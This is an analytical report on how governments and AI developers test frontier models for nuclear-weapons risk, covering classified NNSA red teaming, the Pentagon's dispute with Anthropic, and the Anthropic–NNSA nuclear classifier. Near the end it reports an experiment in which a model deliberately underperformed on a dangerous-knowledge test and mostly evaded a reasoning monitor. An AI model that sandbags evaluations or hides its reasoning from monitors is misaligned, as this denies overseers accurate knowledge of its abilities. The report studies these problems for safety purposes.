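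In September 2026, Anthropic declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Ticong, citing the *Financial Times*, reported concern about the decision among British officials and inside the institute. The Cabinet Office said only that the institute continued to work closely with companies, including Anthropic.

The reason is unclear. Anthropic had limited Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations because people could misuse its hacking and biology skills, and said it was working to widen access. But it had also restricted Mythos 5 to American organisations, after a US government review, and still let British testers examine it. The unauthorised actions in the institute's hacking tests may have made Anthropic more cautious, though that is a guess.

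Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic made generally available, runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1. UK AISI could still test either one later, but it would find any problems too late for Anthropic to fix them before launch.

### The order of 27 February 2026

In the American case, it was the government that withdrew. The dispute began over a military contract and had nothing to do with safety testing. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI deals worth up to $200 million each to develop military uses of their AI. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded unrestricted use for every lawful purpose and set a deadline of 27 February 2026.

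About an hour before the deadline, Trump announced on social media that federal agencies must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. News reports differ on who had to stop immediately. *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reported that most agencies did, and that only the Pentagon had six months to phase the technology out. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reported that the six months applied to agencies in general. If Salem's account is right, NNSA could have continued testing Claude until late August instead of having to stop immediately.

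The Pentagon said that a supplier that restricts a lawful use of a critical technology inserts itself into the chain of command and puts troops at risk. Trump accused Anthropic of trying to make the military obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use and left operational decisions to the military. The company also said that the Pentagon's compromise wording would let the department disregard the safeguards at will. Salem, citing *The Washington Post*, adds that the dispute came to a head over whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an incoming missile in a hypothetical nuclear attack.

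Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Pentagon agreed with OpenAI's prohibition on domestic mass surveillance and its principle that humans are responsible for the use of force. OpenAI later had to amend the deal, and Altman admitted he had rushed it. If the Pentagon could accept similar limits from a competitor, its dispute with Anthropic was probably as much about who set the limits as about the limits themselves.

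The Pentagon notified Anthropic on 4 March that it was a supply chain risk, a designation that keeps its products out of the operations of the department and its contractors (Arms Control Today, *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Federal rules define such a risk as the possibility that an adversary might sabotage or subvert a system. Former defence and intelligence officials, including former CIA director Michael Hayden, told members of Congress that using the measure against an American company set a dangerous precedent (O'Brien and Toropin, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*, 2026). Amodei said Anthropic would challenge the designation in court.

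The scope of the designation could matter to nuclear testing because military contractors also help run the Energy Department's laboratories. Hegseth had said on social media that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Amodei said the formal notice was much narrower and covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of their military contracts.

The order applied to NNSA as a federal agency. NNSA's testers were testing whether members of the public could misuse Claude and did not depend on the model to do their jobs, so there was a reasonable argument that the order was not aimed at them. The Energy Department did not make that argument in public. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem that the department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology" and did not mention an exception for safety tests.

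Stopping the tests would not have made anyone safer from Claude, because any nuclear risk the model posed came from ordinary users, whom the order did not affect. Anthropic reported that more than a million people a day signed up for the chatbot in the week after the order, many of them in sympathy with the company. Anthropic had no nuclear evaluations of its own to use instead. NNSA could have opened an ordinary account, but its testers could not have used classified information on the company's commercial servers.

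### Whether NNSA kept testing Claude

In its system card for Opus 4.6, published about three weeks before the order, Anthropic described the NNSA partnership as continuing. In the April card for Mythos Preview, it wrote that outside groups "including government organizations" had evaluated the model on several risks, among them chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. It did not name the organisations in that passage. They could have included NNSA, but tests by CAISI or UK AISI on chemical and biological risks would also fit the description.

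The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, dated 28 May, lists chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and misaligned behaviour among the risks the company assessed, but not nuclear weapons. The weapons assessments in the June card for Mythos 5 also concern chemical and biological weapons.

These lists don't show that the nuclear tests had ended, because Anthropic changed its own rules at about the same time. In February 2026 it adopted a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The older thresholds covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, while the weapons thresholds in the new cards cover only chemical and biological ones. Nuclear risk could therefore have dropped out of the summaries even if NNSA's work had continued unchanged.

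CAISI's relationship with Anthropic seems to have survived. In May, more than two months after the order, NIST announced that it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships, and Anthropic was one of the two original partners. The renegotiation may have taken place before the order, however. Anthropic also confirmed that it was discussing Mythos Preview with US officials, according to MeriTalk. None of this establishes whether NNSA stopped testing Claude, continued, or stopped and later resumed. The Opus 4.6 card is good evidence that the partnership existed in early February, and the spokesperson announced a review in March but gave no result.

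### The waiver for testing

NSPM-11, a memorandum Trump signed on 5 June 2026, turned the idea behind the February order into a general rule. Section 3 requires the Defense Secretary, the Director of National Intelligence and the heads of other agencies with national security systems to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. Under one of those policies, no company may be able to block, disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on. Agencies can end a contract for default, because the company has failed to perform, or for convenience, which requires no failure.

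The memorandum names no company. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note to its clients, says it targets AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Breaking Defense took the memorandum to be aimed at Anthropic, with a waiver available for Claude Mythos. The National Security Agency was using that model three months after Trump had told agencies to stop using Anthropic's models.

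An agency head may set up a process for granting waivers where national security requires the relationship. The permitted reasons include "test and evaluation arrangements," urgent operational needs, and sharing threat intelligence. A waiver can last at most a year, and the agency must take steps to reduce the risks and supervise the work more closely. The memorandum does not mention renewal.

NNSA's tests would fit this exception well, but they may not need it. The clause applies to contracts, including subcontracts, and may not cover a research partnership in which the government buys nothing. It seems less likely to cover CAISI's agreements, since the Commerce Secretary is not among the memorandum's recipients and CAISI is not buying AI for secret systems. If the clause does apply to NNSA, the Energy Department would need a waiver to keep testing a disfavoured company's model. The Energy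 Secretary would have to report the waiver personally, in writing and within 30 days, to the President's national security adviser and science adviser. The clause does not require anyone to tell Congress, the company's customers or the public that an agency has granted or refused a waiver.

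## How nuclear tests run inside a Top Secret system

Only one classified nuclear test of a commercial AI model has been publicly documented, and few details are available. In April 2024, NNSA specialists began red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in what Anthropic described as a top secret environment. The pilot programme ran through February 2025 and also covered the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as Axios reported in November 2024. In August 2025, Anthropic wrote that NNSA staff had spent a year red teaming Claude models and that the evaluations were continuing, but it did not name the later models.

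NNSA tested Claude 3 Sonnet after Anthropic had released it to the public in March 2024. Anything NNSA found could help the company change a product already on sale or prepare the next one.

Wendin Smith, who ran NNSA's counterterrorism and counterproliferation work, was the agency's spokesperson on the project. Her staff send out the government's nuclear emergency teams and study the crude devices terrorists might build, so they already knew a good deal about where amateurs go wrong. Smith told Axios that the tests looked at whether AI could produce outputs that "potentially represent nuclear or radiological risks".

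### Getting the model in and the findings out

People normally use a chatbot over the internet, and the company's servers compute the answers. A classified network has no internet connection, so someone has to bring a copy of the model inside and run it there. The copy consists of the model's weights and the software that uses them to compute answers.

Anthropic used its partnership with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, to prepare Claude for government use, according to Axios. AWS already ran Claude for commercial customers and had operated a separate cloud for American intelligence agencies since 2014. Neither company has described how Claude's weights were transferred. Amazon probably moved them from one of its own clouds to another, so Anthropic would not have had to hand them to a government laboratory.

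A copy of Claude inside a Top Secret system doesn't change unless someone replaces it, so testers keep using the old version even after Anthropic retrains the model or adds a filter to its public service. Filters that run as separate programs are also missing unless someone installs them. Neither Anthropic nor NNSA has said whether the testers received a model with reduced safeguards, so it is unclear whether they measured what information Claude could provide or what its safeguards allowed.

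Only people with a security clearance can use a Top Secret system, and weapons design work generally requires a Q clearance. Anthropic credits NNSA staff with the red teaming and thanks the national laboratories for their part in the wider collaboration.

On its public service, Anthropic can search conversations for misuse and read the ones its software flags. In the Top Secret system, it cannot see the questions or answers unless some of its employees hold clearances, and it has not said whether any do. Keeping the questions from Anthropic protects the test because the company cannot then train its next model on them, even by accident.

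The classified setting also makes the test harder to run well. CAISI's testers were in daily contact with Anthropic's engineers at critical times and could find out why an attack had failed. NNSA's testers know far more about nuclear weapons than CAISI's do, but they may have less practice at getting a model to answer questions it would normally refuse. If their attempts failed, an engineer without clearance could not read the transcript and suggest something else to try.

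Getting findings out of a classified system is harder than getting a model in. Before anything leaves, an authorized person has to decide that it contains no secrets, and even a list of right and wrong answers could fail that review. Anthropic received high-level metrics and guidance. After a year it also received a list of nuclear risk indicators, which NNSA had written at a level it could share. Anthropic used the list to build a filter for public conversations.

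Anthropic thought this information barrier was harder to deal with than any technical problem. Anthropic also had to protect its users' data, so NNSA could not simply read real conversations to learn what the public asks Claude about nuclear weapons.

### Restricted Data needs its own approval

Approval for Top Secret information does not automatically cover Restricted Data. On 30 June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud, again with AWS, for Secret/Restricted Data. It described this as the first cloud with "enterprise authorization" to process such data, which presumably means the approval covers NNSA's sites as a whole.

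The announcement doesn't explain whether the 2024 tests could involve Restricted Data. If Claude had answered a secret design question correctly, the answer would probably have been Restricted Data, and the computer holding it would have needed approval to hold such data. The Top Secret environment may have had a narrower approval of its own, or the testers may have avoided questions whose answers would be Restricted Data, giving up part of the advantage of testing in secret.

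The new cloud connects NNSA's laboratories, plants and other sites, which used to be harder to link. Specialists from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia could test a company's model installed there without each laboratory building its own test system. But NNSA listed the cloud's uses as product development, digital engineering, simulation, data analysis and the agency's first projects under the Genesis Mission, and did not mention testing commercial models for risk.

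### Models that the laboratories use for their own work

Weapons laboratories also install commercial models to help their scientists. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that researchers at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia would use its technology, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*. Their projects included protecting the power grid, treating disease and reducing the risk of nuclear war.

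By August 2025, OpenAI's o-series reasoning models were running on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer that had moved to a classified network earlier that year (NNSA, 2025). All three weapons laboratories share the machine, and its uses include studying how plutonium ages. NNSA has also used AI in engineering. In June 2026 it presented Aires Tide, an experimental flight test vehicle whose developers used AI, supercomputers and 3D printing to get from design to flight testing quickly and cheaply (NNSA, 2026).

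A weapons scientist gives the model secrets and wants it to be as helpful as possible, whereas a tester plays an outsider and withholds the secrets to see whether the model produces them anyway. The Venado installation is therefore not evidence of what a member of the public could get from ChatGPT, although the scientists who use it must have a fair idea of what the models know.

NNSA said Los Alamos had worked with OpenAI on earlier projects that improved AI safety and assessed the models' reasoning. It also listed "effective guardrails against biological threats" among Venado's research subjects, but did not mention a test for nuclear weapons risk.

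Even less is publicly known about tests of Google's and xAI's models. The companies' agreements with CAISI allow testing in classified environments, but there is no public account of a nuclear test of either company's models at a weapons laboratory.

Testing and use overlapped in Anthropic's case too. The company has described its work with NNSA as an assessment of proliferation risk, while Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) described it as a search for ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments. Both may be accurate, since a government that wants to run a model on its secret networks has its own reasons to learn how the model behaves there.

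### What secret questions and cleared graders add

A test writer with access to Restricted Data can ask about the steps that the published literature leaves out or gets wrong. The writer can also use current threat intelligence to find the steps where real weapons programmes got stuck. Uncleared experts have to guess which steps these are.

Keeping questions on a classified network should also prevent a model from scoring well because it has seen the answers in training or on the internet. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* reports that a web-browsing model's success rate on the hardest group of hacking puzzles fell from 29.6% to 17.7% after the company removed the attempts in which the model had found hints or solutions online.

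The largest gain is probably in marking. In a hypothetical test, a model answers 60 questions whose correct answers are secret, and gets 10 right. Cleared graders, who know the answers, give it a score of 10. Uncleared graders can only judge whether an answer sounds plausible. If they accept 90% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, they accept 9 right answers and 25 wrong ones, for a score of 34.

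If R is the number of answers the model truly gets right, the uncleared graders will on average record

0.9 × R + 0.5 × (60 − R) = 30 + 0.4 × R.

| Truly right, out of 60 | Cleared graders record | Uncleared graders record, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 10 | 10 | 34 |
| 20 | 20 | 38 |
| 60 | 60 | 54 |

A model with no knowledge scores 30, and a model with twice the knowledge of the one in the example scores only 4 points more. That difference is easy to miss because chance variation in how graders mark wrong answers would by itself move the total by 3 or 4 points from one test to the next.

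Someone who knew the two acceptance rates could calculate the true score, since (34 − 30) / 0.4 = 10. But only a cleared person marking a sample of the answers could measure those rates. The calculation also multiplies any error in the score by 2.5, so a chance variation of 3.7 points becomes an uncertainty of about 9 answers either way, nearly as large as the true score.

The acceptance rates may also change from model to model. Suppose a new version knows no more than the old one but writes more convincingly, and the graders now accept 70% of its wrong answers. They will record a score of 44, and the developer may report a jump in nuclear risk that hasn't happened. Scoring a model too low is more dangerous. If the secret answers contradict what textbooks suggest, the graders might accept only 30% of the right ones. The original model would then score 28, which is less than a model that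 knew nothing would score.

### Nuclear tests without secrets

Developers can avoid the marking problem by asking only questions whose answers are public. OpenAI did this for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. The *GPT-4.5 System Card* says that using no classified information or Restricted Data limited the company's ability to assess some steps in weapons development, and that a comprehensive evaluation "will require collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy".

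Jake Hecla, a nuclear security researcher at MIT, wrote both of OpenAI's tests. One has 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering, emphasizing topics relevant to the spread of weapons. The other has 87 harder questions that require expert knowledge, including practical knowledge that specialists seldom write down. OpenAI's deep research model scored highest on both, with 77% and 74% respectively. GPT-4.5 did markedly better than the older GPT-4o on the harder test.

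Using only the unclassified information it had, OpenAI concluded that GPT-4.5 could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon. The test scores alone don't support that conclusion very well. OpenAI gave human experts' results for several of its biology tests but not for the nuclear ones, so a reader can't tell whether a score of 74% matches a good student or a specialist. It also rated the model's chemical and biological risk as medium but gave nuclear risk no separate rating. The conclusion seems to depend as much on OpenAI's argument that plutonium and enriched uranium are hard to get.

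OpenAI soon lowered the priority of nuclear risk. In April 2025 it revised its policy on which dangerous abilities to test for and guard against. The revision made "Nuclear and Radiological" one of several research categories, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines these as areas that could pose a risk of severe harm but do not yet meet the company's criteria for tracking.

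OpenAI gave its reasons more fully in its May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to comply with Californian and European law. It wrote that much of the knowledge needed for a working nuclear weapon is classified, that the material and equipment are hard to obtain, and that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context". OpenAI therefore mainly builds safeguards against biological and chemical threats. It said it would keep working on nuclear scenarios and consult "national security stakeholders" about how to assess them.

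One of that framework's four risk categories covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. But the threshold for a model that could help novices mentions only biological and chemical threats, and the examples for the next threshold up are biological. A model could therefore become much better at nuclear weapons design without clearly crossing either threshold.

The latest system cards follow the same pattern. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, rates the model "Critical" for hacking, the highest level in OpenAI's scheme, and "High" for biology and chemistry. It places the model below "High" for improving AI itself and gives no nuclear rating. The capability chapters of the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, cover the same subjects. The Energy Department may have tested these models, but OpenAI's ratings don't indicate that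 it did.

The Frontier Model Forum ran into the same barrier at workshops it held in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a research organisation, where experts warned that progress was difficult without nuclear expertise and highly classified information. According to the Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), developers without realistic information about threats struggle to design good tests or decide which results should count as dangerous. The workshops covered theft and sabotage at civilian nuclear facilities, not weapons design. The Forum now hopes to develop tests for those risks without using sensitive information.

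### Whether a clean result means anything

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, suspects that these efforts guard against something the models could not do anyway. According to the institute, Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, considers Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon "both a magic trick and security theater". A language model is limited by its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, it doesn't need a filter to stop it revealing them.

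Khlaaf was criticizing the filter, but the argument also applies to the test. If Claude's training text contained no secrets, a clean result may show only that, and would not be evidence that the testers were skilled or the safeguards strong.

OpenAI says it filters its training data to remove sensitive content that could help weapons spread. At Oak Ridge, an Energy Department laboratory, 14 teams spent a day in May 2025 trying ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other models on nuclear energy research. *Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models* (Almeldein, Alnaggar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the most significant limitation was that the models could not use in-house nuclear data. Teams that worked with restricted simulation software could not get the models to write input files that ran, despite extensive prompting.

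The same workshop also produced evidence against Khlaaf's argument. One team found that a model had correctly worked out from scattered sources which medical isotopes a particular research reactor could make. The subject was harmless, but the same skill worried the government in the *Progressive* case.

Dobson and Selden designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information in the Nth Country Experiment, and John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, did the same in 1976. Zhang and Henderson recount that the government classified Phillips's work. A model trained only on public text could therefore produce secret information, and a test should measure how close it comes to doing so.

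A model might also help someone who already has secrets. Engineers in a foreign weapons programme could supply their own data and ask it to write software or interpret a failed experiment. Claude's lack of information about American weapon designs would not prevent this. The Oak Ridge results suggest that models were not very good at such tasks in May 2025, but they have since become much better at programming.

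Khlaaf's argument is strongest against a clean result with no other evidence supporting it. Chemists handle the same problem by running a positive control, a sample they know contains the substance they are looking for. If the test misses the substance in that sample, its other negative results are weak evidence that the substance is absent.

For a nuclear test, the control would be a model that testers know contains the secret knowledge. NNSA could make one by fine-tuning a model on selected weapons documents inside its classified system. It would then give red teamers the altered model and the original without telling them which was which. If they found the planted knowledge in the altered model and nothing in the original, that would be evidence that the original lacks that knowledge.

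A clean result is stronger evidence that a model lacks dangerous knowledge when the testers are better at finding it. As a hypothetical example, suppose that before the test there is a 30% chance that a commercial model holds some dangerous piece of knowledge, and that the testers never raise a false alarm. If the controls show that the testers find such knowledge 80% of the time when it is there, a clean result lowers the chance to about 8% (0.06 out of 0.76). If they find it only 20% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 26% (0.24 out of 0.94).

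NNSA could build a control to check its testers by fine-tuning an open-weight model on nuclear secrets, which would require no company's permission. Fine-tuning Claude would give a closer comparison but would need Anthropic's agreement. The altered weights would have to stay in the classified system permanently because they would contain the secrets. Memorandum 25 required NNSA to test fine-tuned models where appropriate, but the purpose was to find out what an improved model could do, not to check the testers. It is not publicly known whether NNSA has ever run such a control.

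Even a good control could overstate how well testers can find the danger that is most plausible in practice. A model fine-tuned on the answer only has to recall it, whereas a commercial model would more likely have to reason its way there over a long conversation. Testers who are good at drawing out a memorised fact may be poor at leading a model through a derivation.

A model might also hide what it knows. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI then told it to avoid detection as well, and a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly 100% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

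Both models were following instructions, so the experiment is not evidence that either would hold back in a real test. But it does mean that nuclear scientists could not rely on reading a model's reasoning to tell whether it had held back. NNSA could also instruct some of its control models to conceal the planted knowledge and see whether the red teamers still found it.

### How much the knowledge matters without the material

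The Frontier Model Forum reports that the main obstacle for a would-be bomb maker is access to high-quality nuclear material, more than hazardous knowledge. It suggests that strengthening security at nuclear sites may be more useful than focusing on what AI models can do. Its members have an interest in that conclusion, since it shifts much of the burden from their products to those sites. But the National Security Archive, which doesn't sell AI models, also regards material as the greatest barrier.

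Suppose, again using invented figures, that a terrorist group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting enough material and, if it succeeds, a 1 in 10 chance of making a working weapon. Its overall chance is 1 in 10,000. A model that doubled the group's chance of making a working weapon would raise the overall chance to 1 in 5,000, and halving its chance of getting the material would cancel that increase. Knowledge matters much more for a government that already has the material, but such a government can usually hire physicists.

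The two obstacles are related, because a model might help with the theft. The Forum's experts thought AI could in theory piece together public information about a site's layout and operations, refine a plan of attack, or write convincing messages to deceive staff. Civilian nuclear operators have long published a good deal about themselves, which was less risky when attackers had to request the documents and read them themselves.

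Testing these abilities would require different experts and different secrets from testing weapons design. The graders would need to know how particular sites protect themselves, and much of that knowledge is sensitive or classified, depending on the country. NNSA also works on the security of nuclear material, so it could run such tests, but Anthropic's account of the Claude project concerns weapons development and does not mention them.

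The argument from materials is also weaker for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. They need no plutonium or enriched uranium, and hospitals and factories routinely use radioactive sources. OpenAI's 87 harder questions covered both nuclear and radiological weapons, and Smith named both risks when she described NNSA's tests. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published separate results for the two.

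## From classified findings to a filter on public chatbots

In 2025 Anthropic and NNSA used a year of secret red teaming to build a classifier that identifies conversations with Claude that may be about developing a nuclear weapon. Anthropic compared it to an email spam filter. Spam filters learn from millions of real messages that people have marked as junk, but Anthropic and NNSA had to build their classifier without a similar collection of real conversations. This was because NNSA's specialists could not tell the engineers most of what they knew, and the engineers could not show NNSA what Claude's users write.

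### The nuclear risk indicators

NNSA dealt with its half of the problem by writing a list of nuclear risk indicators, which are topics and details that distinguish a conversation possibly about weapons development from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The list is controlled information, so Anthropic's engineers could presumably use it without security clearances.

Such a list can leave out the reasons behind it, so an engineer can learn that a subject is a warning sign without learning which weapons problem it relates to or whether Claude ever answered a question about it correctly. Export control lists work similarly. They name equipment that a company may not ship without a licence, and a customs officer can enforce them without knowing how a weapon works.

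The choice of topics still reveals something, as the bibliography of the Nth Country Experiment would have if reviewers had not blacked it out. A more specific list of indicators would make a better filter but also a better guide for a weapons designer. NNSA had to compromise, and outsiders can't tell how specific its list is. If it left out the most revealing details, the classifier may miss the conversations that would most worry a weapons scientist.

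### How both sides checked the classifier

NNSA also gave Anthropic some example prompts, which Anthropic used to generate hundreds of synthetic prompts, some concerning and some benign, each with an expected label. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which confirmed that the classifier's scores matched the labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier using NNSA's comments, and they repeated the process.

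This arrangement avoided much of the difficulty of grading answers, which makes it so hard for a company to test models for nuclear risk alone. Telling a developer that a question sounds worrying reveals much less than telling it whether an answer is correct, particularly when the question contains nothing classified.

The synthetic prompts came from NNSA's examples, and Axios reported that Anthropic used synthetic prompts both to train the classifier and to test it. Anthropic has not said whether it kept a separate set for the final test. If its engineers corrected the classifier's mistakes and then tested it on the same prompts, or on close variants, the final score would overstate how well it handles new prompts.

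### What the test results imply

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that Anthropic tested the classifier on more than 300 prompts. In its August 2025 announcement, the company said the classifier detected 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. Axios first reported that the classifier had mistaken 5.2% of benign conversations for harmful ones, but later corrected this to say that it had mistaken 5.2% of harmful conversations for benign ones.

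Anthropic did not publish how many of the prompts were harmful, but the percentages are enough to work it out. The classifier raised no false alarms, so all its errors were harmful prompts that it missed. If h is the harmful share of the prompts, then

0.052 × h = 0.038, so h ≈ 0.73.

About 73% of the prompts were therefore harmful, which in a set of 300 means about 219 harmful prompts and 81 benign ones. A slightly larger set of 315 fits the rounded figures exactly. If 231 prompts were harmful and 84 benign, and the filter missed 12 of the harmful ones, the detection rate would be 94.8% and the accuracy 96.2%.

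Accuracy depends heavily on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. A filter that flagged every prompt would have scored 73% in Anthropic's test. In real traffic, where almost nobody is trying to build a bomb, a filter that flagged nothing would score nearly 100%. The 96% accuracy that most news reports led with is therefore a poor guide to how well the classifier works in practice. The rates at which it misses harmful prompts and flags harmless ones matter more.

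The false-alarm rate comes from only about 81 benign prompts. If a filter wrongly flags a share f of benign prompts, the chance that it flags none of 81 is (1 − f)^81. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of benign prompts would therefore have about a 44% chance of a perfect score, and one that wrongly flags 3.7% would have about a 5% chance. Under the rule of three, a statistical shortcut for this calculation, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3/n after no errors in n trials, which here is 3/81, or 3.7%.

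Even a rate of 3.7% matters because harmless conversations about nuclear subjects vastly outnumber dangerous ones. Suppose Claude's users hold 100,000 ordinary conversations about nuclear subjects in one month, along with 100 worrying ones. At the tested detection rate, the classifier would catch 95 of the worrying ones.

| True false-alarm rate | False alarms | Real cases caught | Share of flags that are real |
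|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 3,700 | 95 | 2.5% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 95 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 95 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 95 | 90% |

The test result is consistent with every row. In the first row, a reviewer would read about 40 flagged conversations to find one real case. At ten minutes each, reviewing the month's flags would take more than 600 hours, or roughly four people's full-time work. In the last row, nearly every flag would deserve attention.

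A larger test could have narrowed this range. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1%, Anthropic would need to test about 3,000 benign prompts without a false alarm. Anyone who teaches nuclear engineering or works in a hospital's radiology department could write such prompts, since writing harmless questions requires no secret knowledge.

The 5.2% miss rate is also uncertain, though less so, since 12 misses among 231 harmful prompts would be consistent with a true rate between about 3% and 9%. How much protection the filter gives depends on the user. Someone who knows nothing about it and asks many worrying questions will probably trigger it sooner or later. A careful attacker would look for a style of question that gets through and keep using it, so the average miss rate on Anthropic's synthetic prompts is a poor guide to how often the filter would stop that person.

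### What happened on real traffic

When Anthropic announced the classifier, it was already running on a percentage of Claude's traffic as an "experimental addition" to the company's safeguards. Anthropic did not disclose the percentage, which determines how many concerning conversations the classifier can catch. If it covered a random tenth of conversations, it would detect about 9.5% of the concerning ones, despite its high test score. But a user who held 20 worrying conversations would have roughly an 86% chance of being flagged at least once, if each conversation had the same independent chance of being caught.

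Accounts differed on what happens to a flagged conversation. In August 2025, Salem (2025) wrote in *NNSA teams up with AI company on tool* that Anthropic was developing a way to block concerning conversations. Anthropic described a system that identifies concerning queries in real time and monitors traffic for misuse, which doesn't necessarily stop Claude from answering. Monitoring can come too late to prevent the first dangerous answer, but it reveals less to an attacker, because a user who gets no refusal can't tell which questions were flagged. A filter that blocks openly lets a patient user map its boundaries, and the boundaries here follow a list that NNSA wants to keep controlled.

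The classifier raised false alarms on real conversations that the test on synthetic ones had not predicted. During what Anthropic called recent events in the Middle East, presumably the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, it flagged some harmless conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic had written that the test result suggested the system would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. The news conversations were none of these, but flagging them still meant that the true false-alarm rate was above zero.

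Anthropic caught these mistakes with a second tool called hierarchical summarization. It reviews several flagged conversations together, and the extra context showed that these were discussions of current events. A question about how close a country is to having a bomb may look suspicious alone but ordinary among many similar questions. This reduces the work for human reviewers, but the tool could also make mistakes, such as clearing a user who hid a few serious questions among many about the news.

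The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own red teamers, who were sending deliberately concerning prompts as part of routine testing and did not know it was running. This was better evidence than the synthetic test in one respect, because the red teamers had no reason to make their prompts easy or hard for this classifier. But Anthropic did not publish how many of their prompts it missed, and it is unclear whether the prompts would have worried a weapons scientist or only sounded alarming to non-experts.

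Anthropic wrote that the classifier performed well on real traffic but gave no detection or false-alarm rate for that traffic. Missed cases are especially hard to measure because unflagged conversations normally get no further attention. Anthropic could estimate the number by reviewing a random sample of them. In the invented example, however, the classifier misses only 5 dangerous conversations among nearly 100,000 harmless ones, so reviewers would have to read about 20,000 to find one. Planting test conversations in the traffic, as the red teamers did by accident, would take much less work.

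NNSA's specialists can't freely read users' conversations, a problem the synthetic prompts had avoided, so Anthropic's staff decided which flagged conversations were benign. They can easily recognise a discussion of the news, but they are much less able to judge a technical exchange with someone who claims to be a graduate student, which is where NNSA's knowledge would help most.

### Trusting the people who write the list

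Oliver Stephenson, an AI specialist at the Federation of American Scientists, told WIRED in 2025 that he welcomed cooperation between AI companies and the government. But he warned that secrecy requires a great deal of trust in the people who decide what goes into such classifiers.

The testing does little to reduce the need for that trust. NNSA wrote the indicators, supplied the example prompts and confirmed the results. High agreement therefore means that the classifier closely matches NNSA's idea of a dangerous conversation, but it isn't evidence that the idea is right. If NNSA overlooked a route to a weapon, the synthetic prompts would probably omit it too, and the classifier could score 100% while missing every conversation about it.

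The list could also be too broad. Officials have a reason to include more topics than necessary, because they will be blamed if a weapons programme is missed but not if a student's homework is flagged. Students, journalists and arms control researchers would then have legitimate questions flagged, and they could not contest a rule that they aren't allowed to read. Anthropic's results show no sign that this happened on a large scale, but they are a weak check because they include few benign prompts.

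There is a reasonable case for trusting NNSA anyway. Few other people know what a real weapons programme needs, and a published list would help the people it is meant to catch. If Anthropic had instead guessed at the warning signs from public literature, outsiders would have had to trust a company with less knowledge. The Federation's researchers could not simply write a better list and test it, since they would face the same secrecy.

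Outsiders could check part of the system without seeing NNSA's list of indicators. Universities could supply thousands of harmless questions, and Anthropic could publish how many the classifier flagged. Testing for missed cases requires people with security clearances, but weapons scientists at a laboratory that had no part in the list could do it. They could write concerning prompts from their own knowledge, and the classifier's score on those would test NNSA's choice of indicators. Neither NNSA nor Anthropic has announced a check of this kind.

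### Whether other developers adopted it

Anthropic said it was making the resources available so that other leading companies could build similar safeguards, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that they could easily do so. Anthropic planned to share the resources through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

There is no public record that any of them adopted the classifier or received NNSA's indicators. The Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* on nuclear security (January 2026) lists classifiers that flag keywords as one of several possible safeguards and links to Anthropic's work, but does not mention a member using one. The Forum described "substantial uncertainty" about which further measures are needed and which industry is best placed to take them.

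A company's silence about a nuclear filter is weaker evidence that it has none than similar silence would be for most products. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, a page describing its joint work on nuclear and radiological threats, the organisation releases material from that work only after experts have reviewed it. It worries about information hazards and attention hazards, in which publicity draws people to a harmful idea they would otherwise have ignored. A company could be running a nuclear filter and see no advantage in announcing it.

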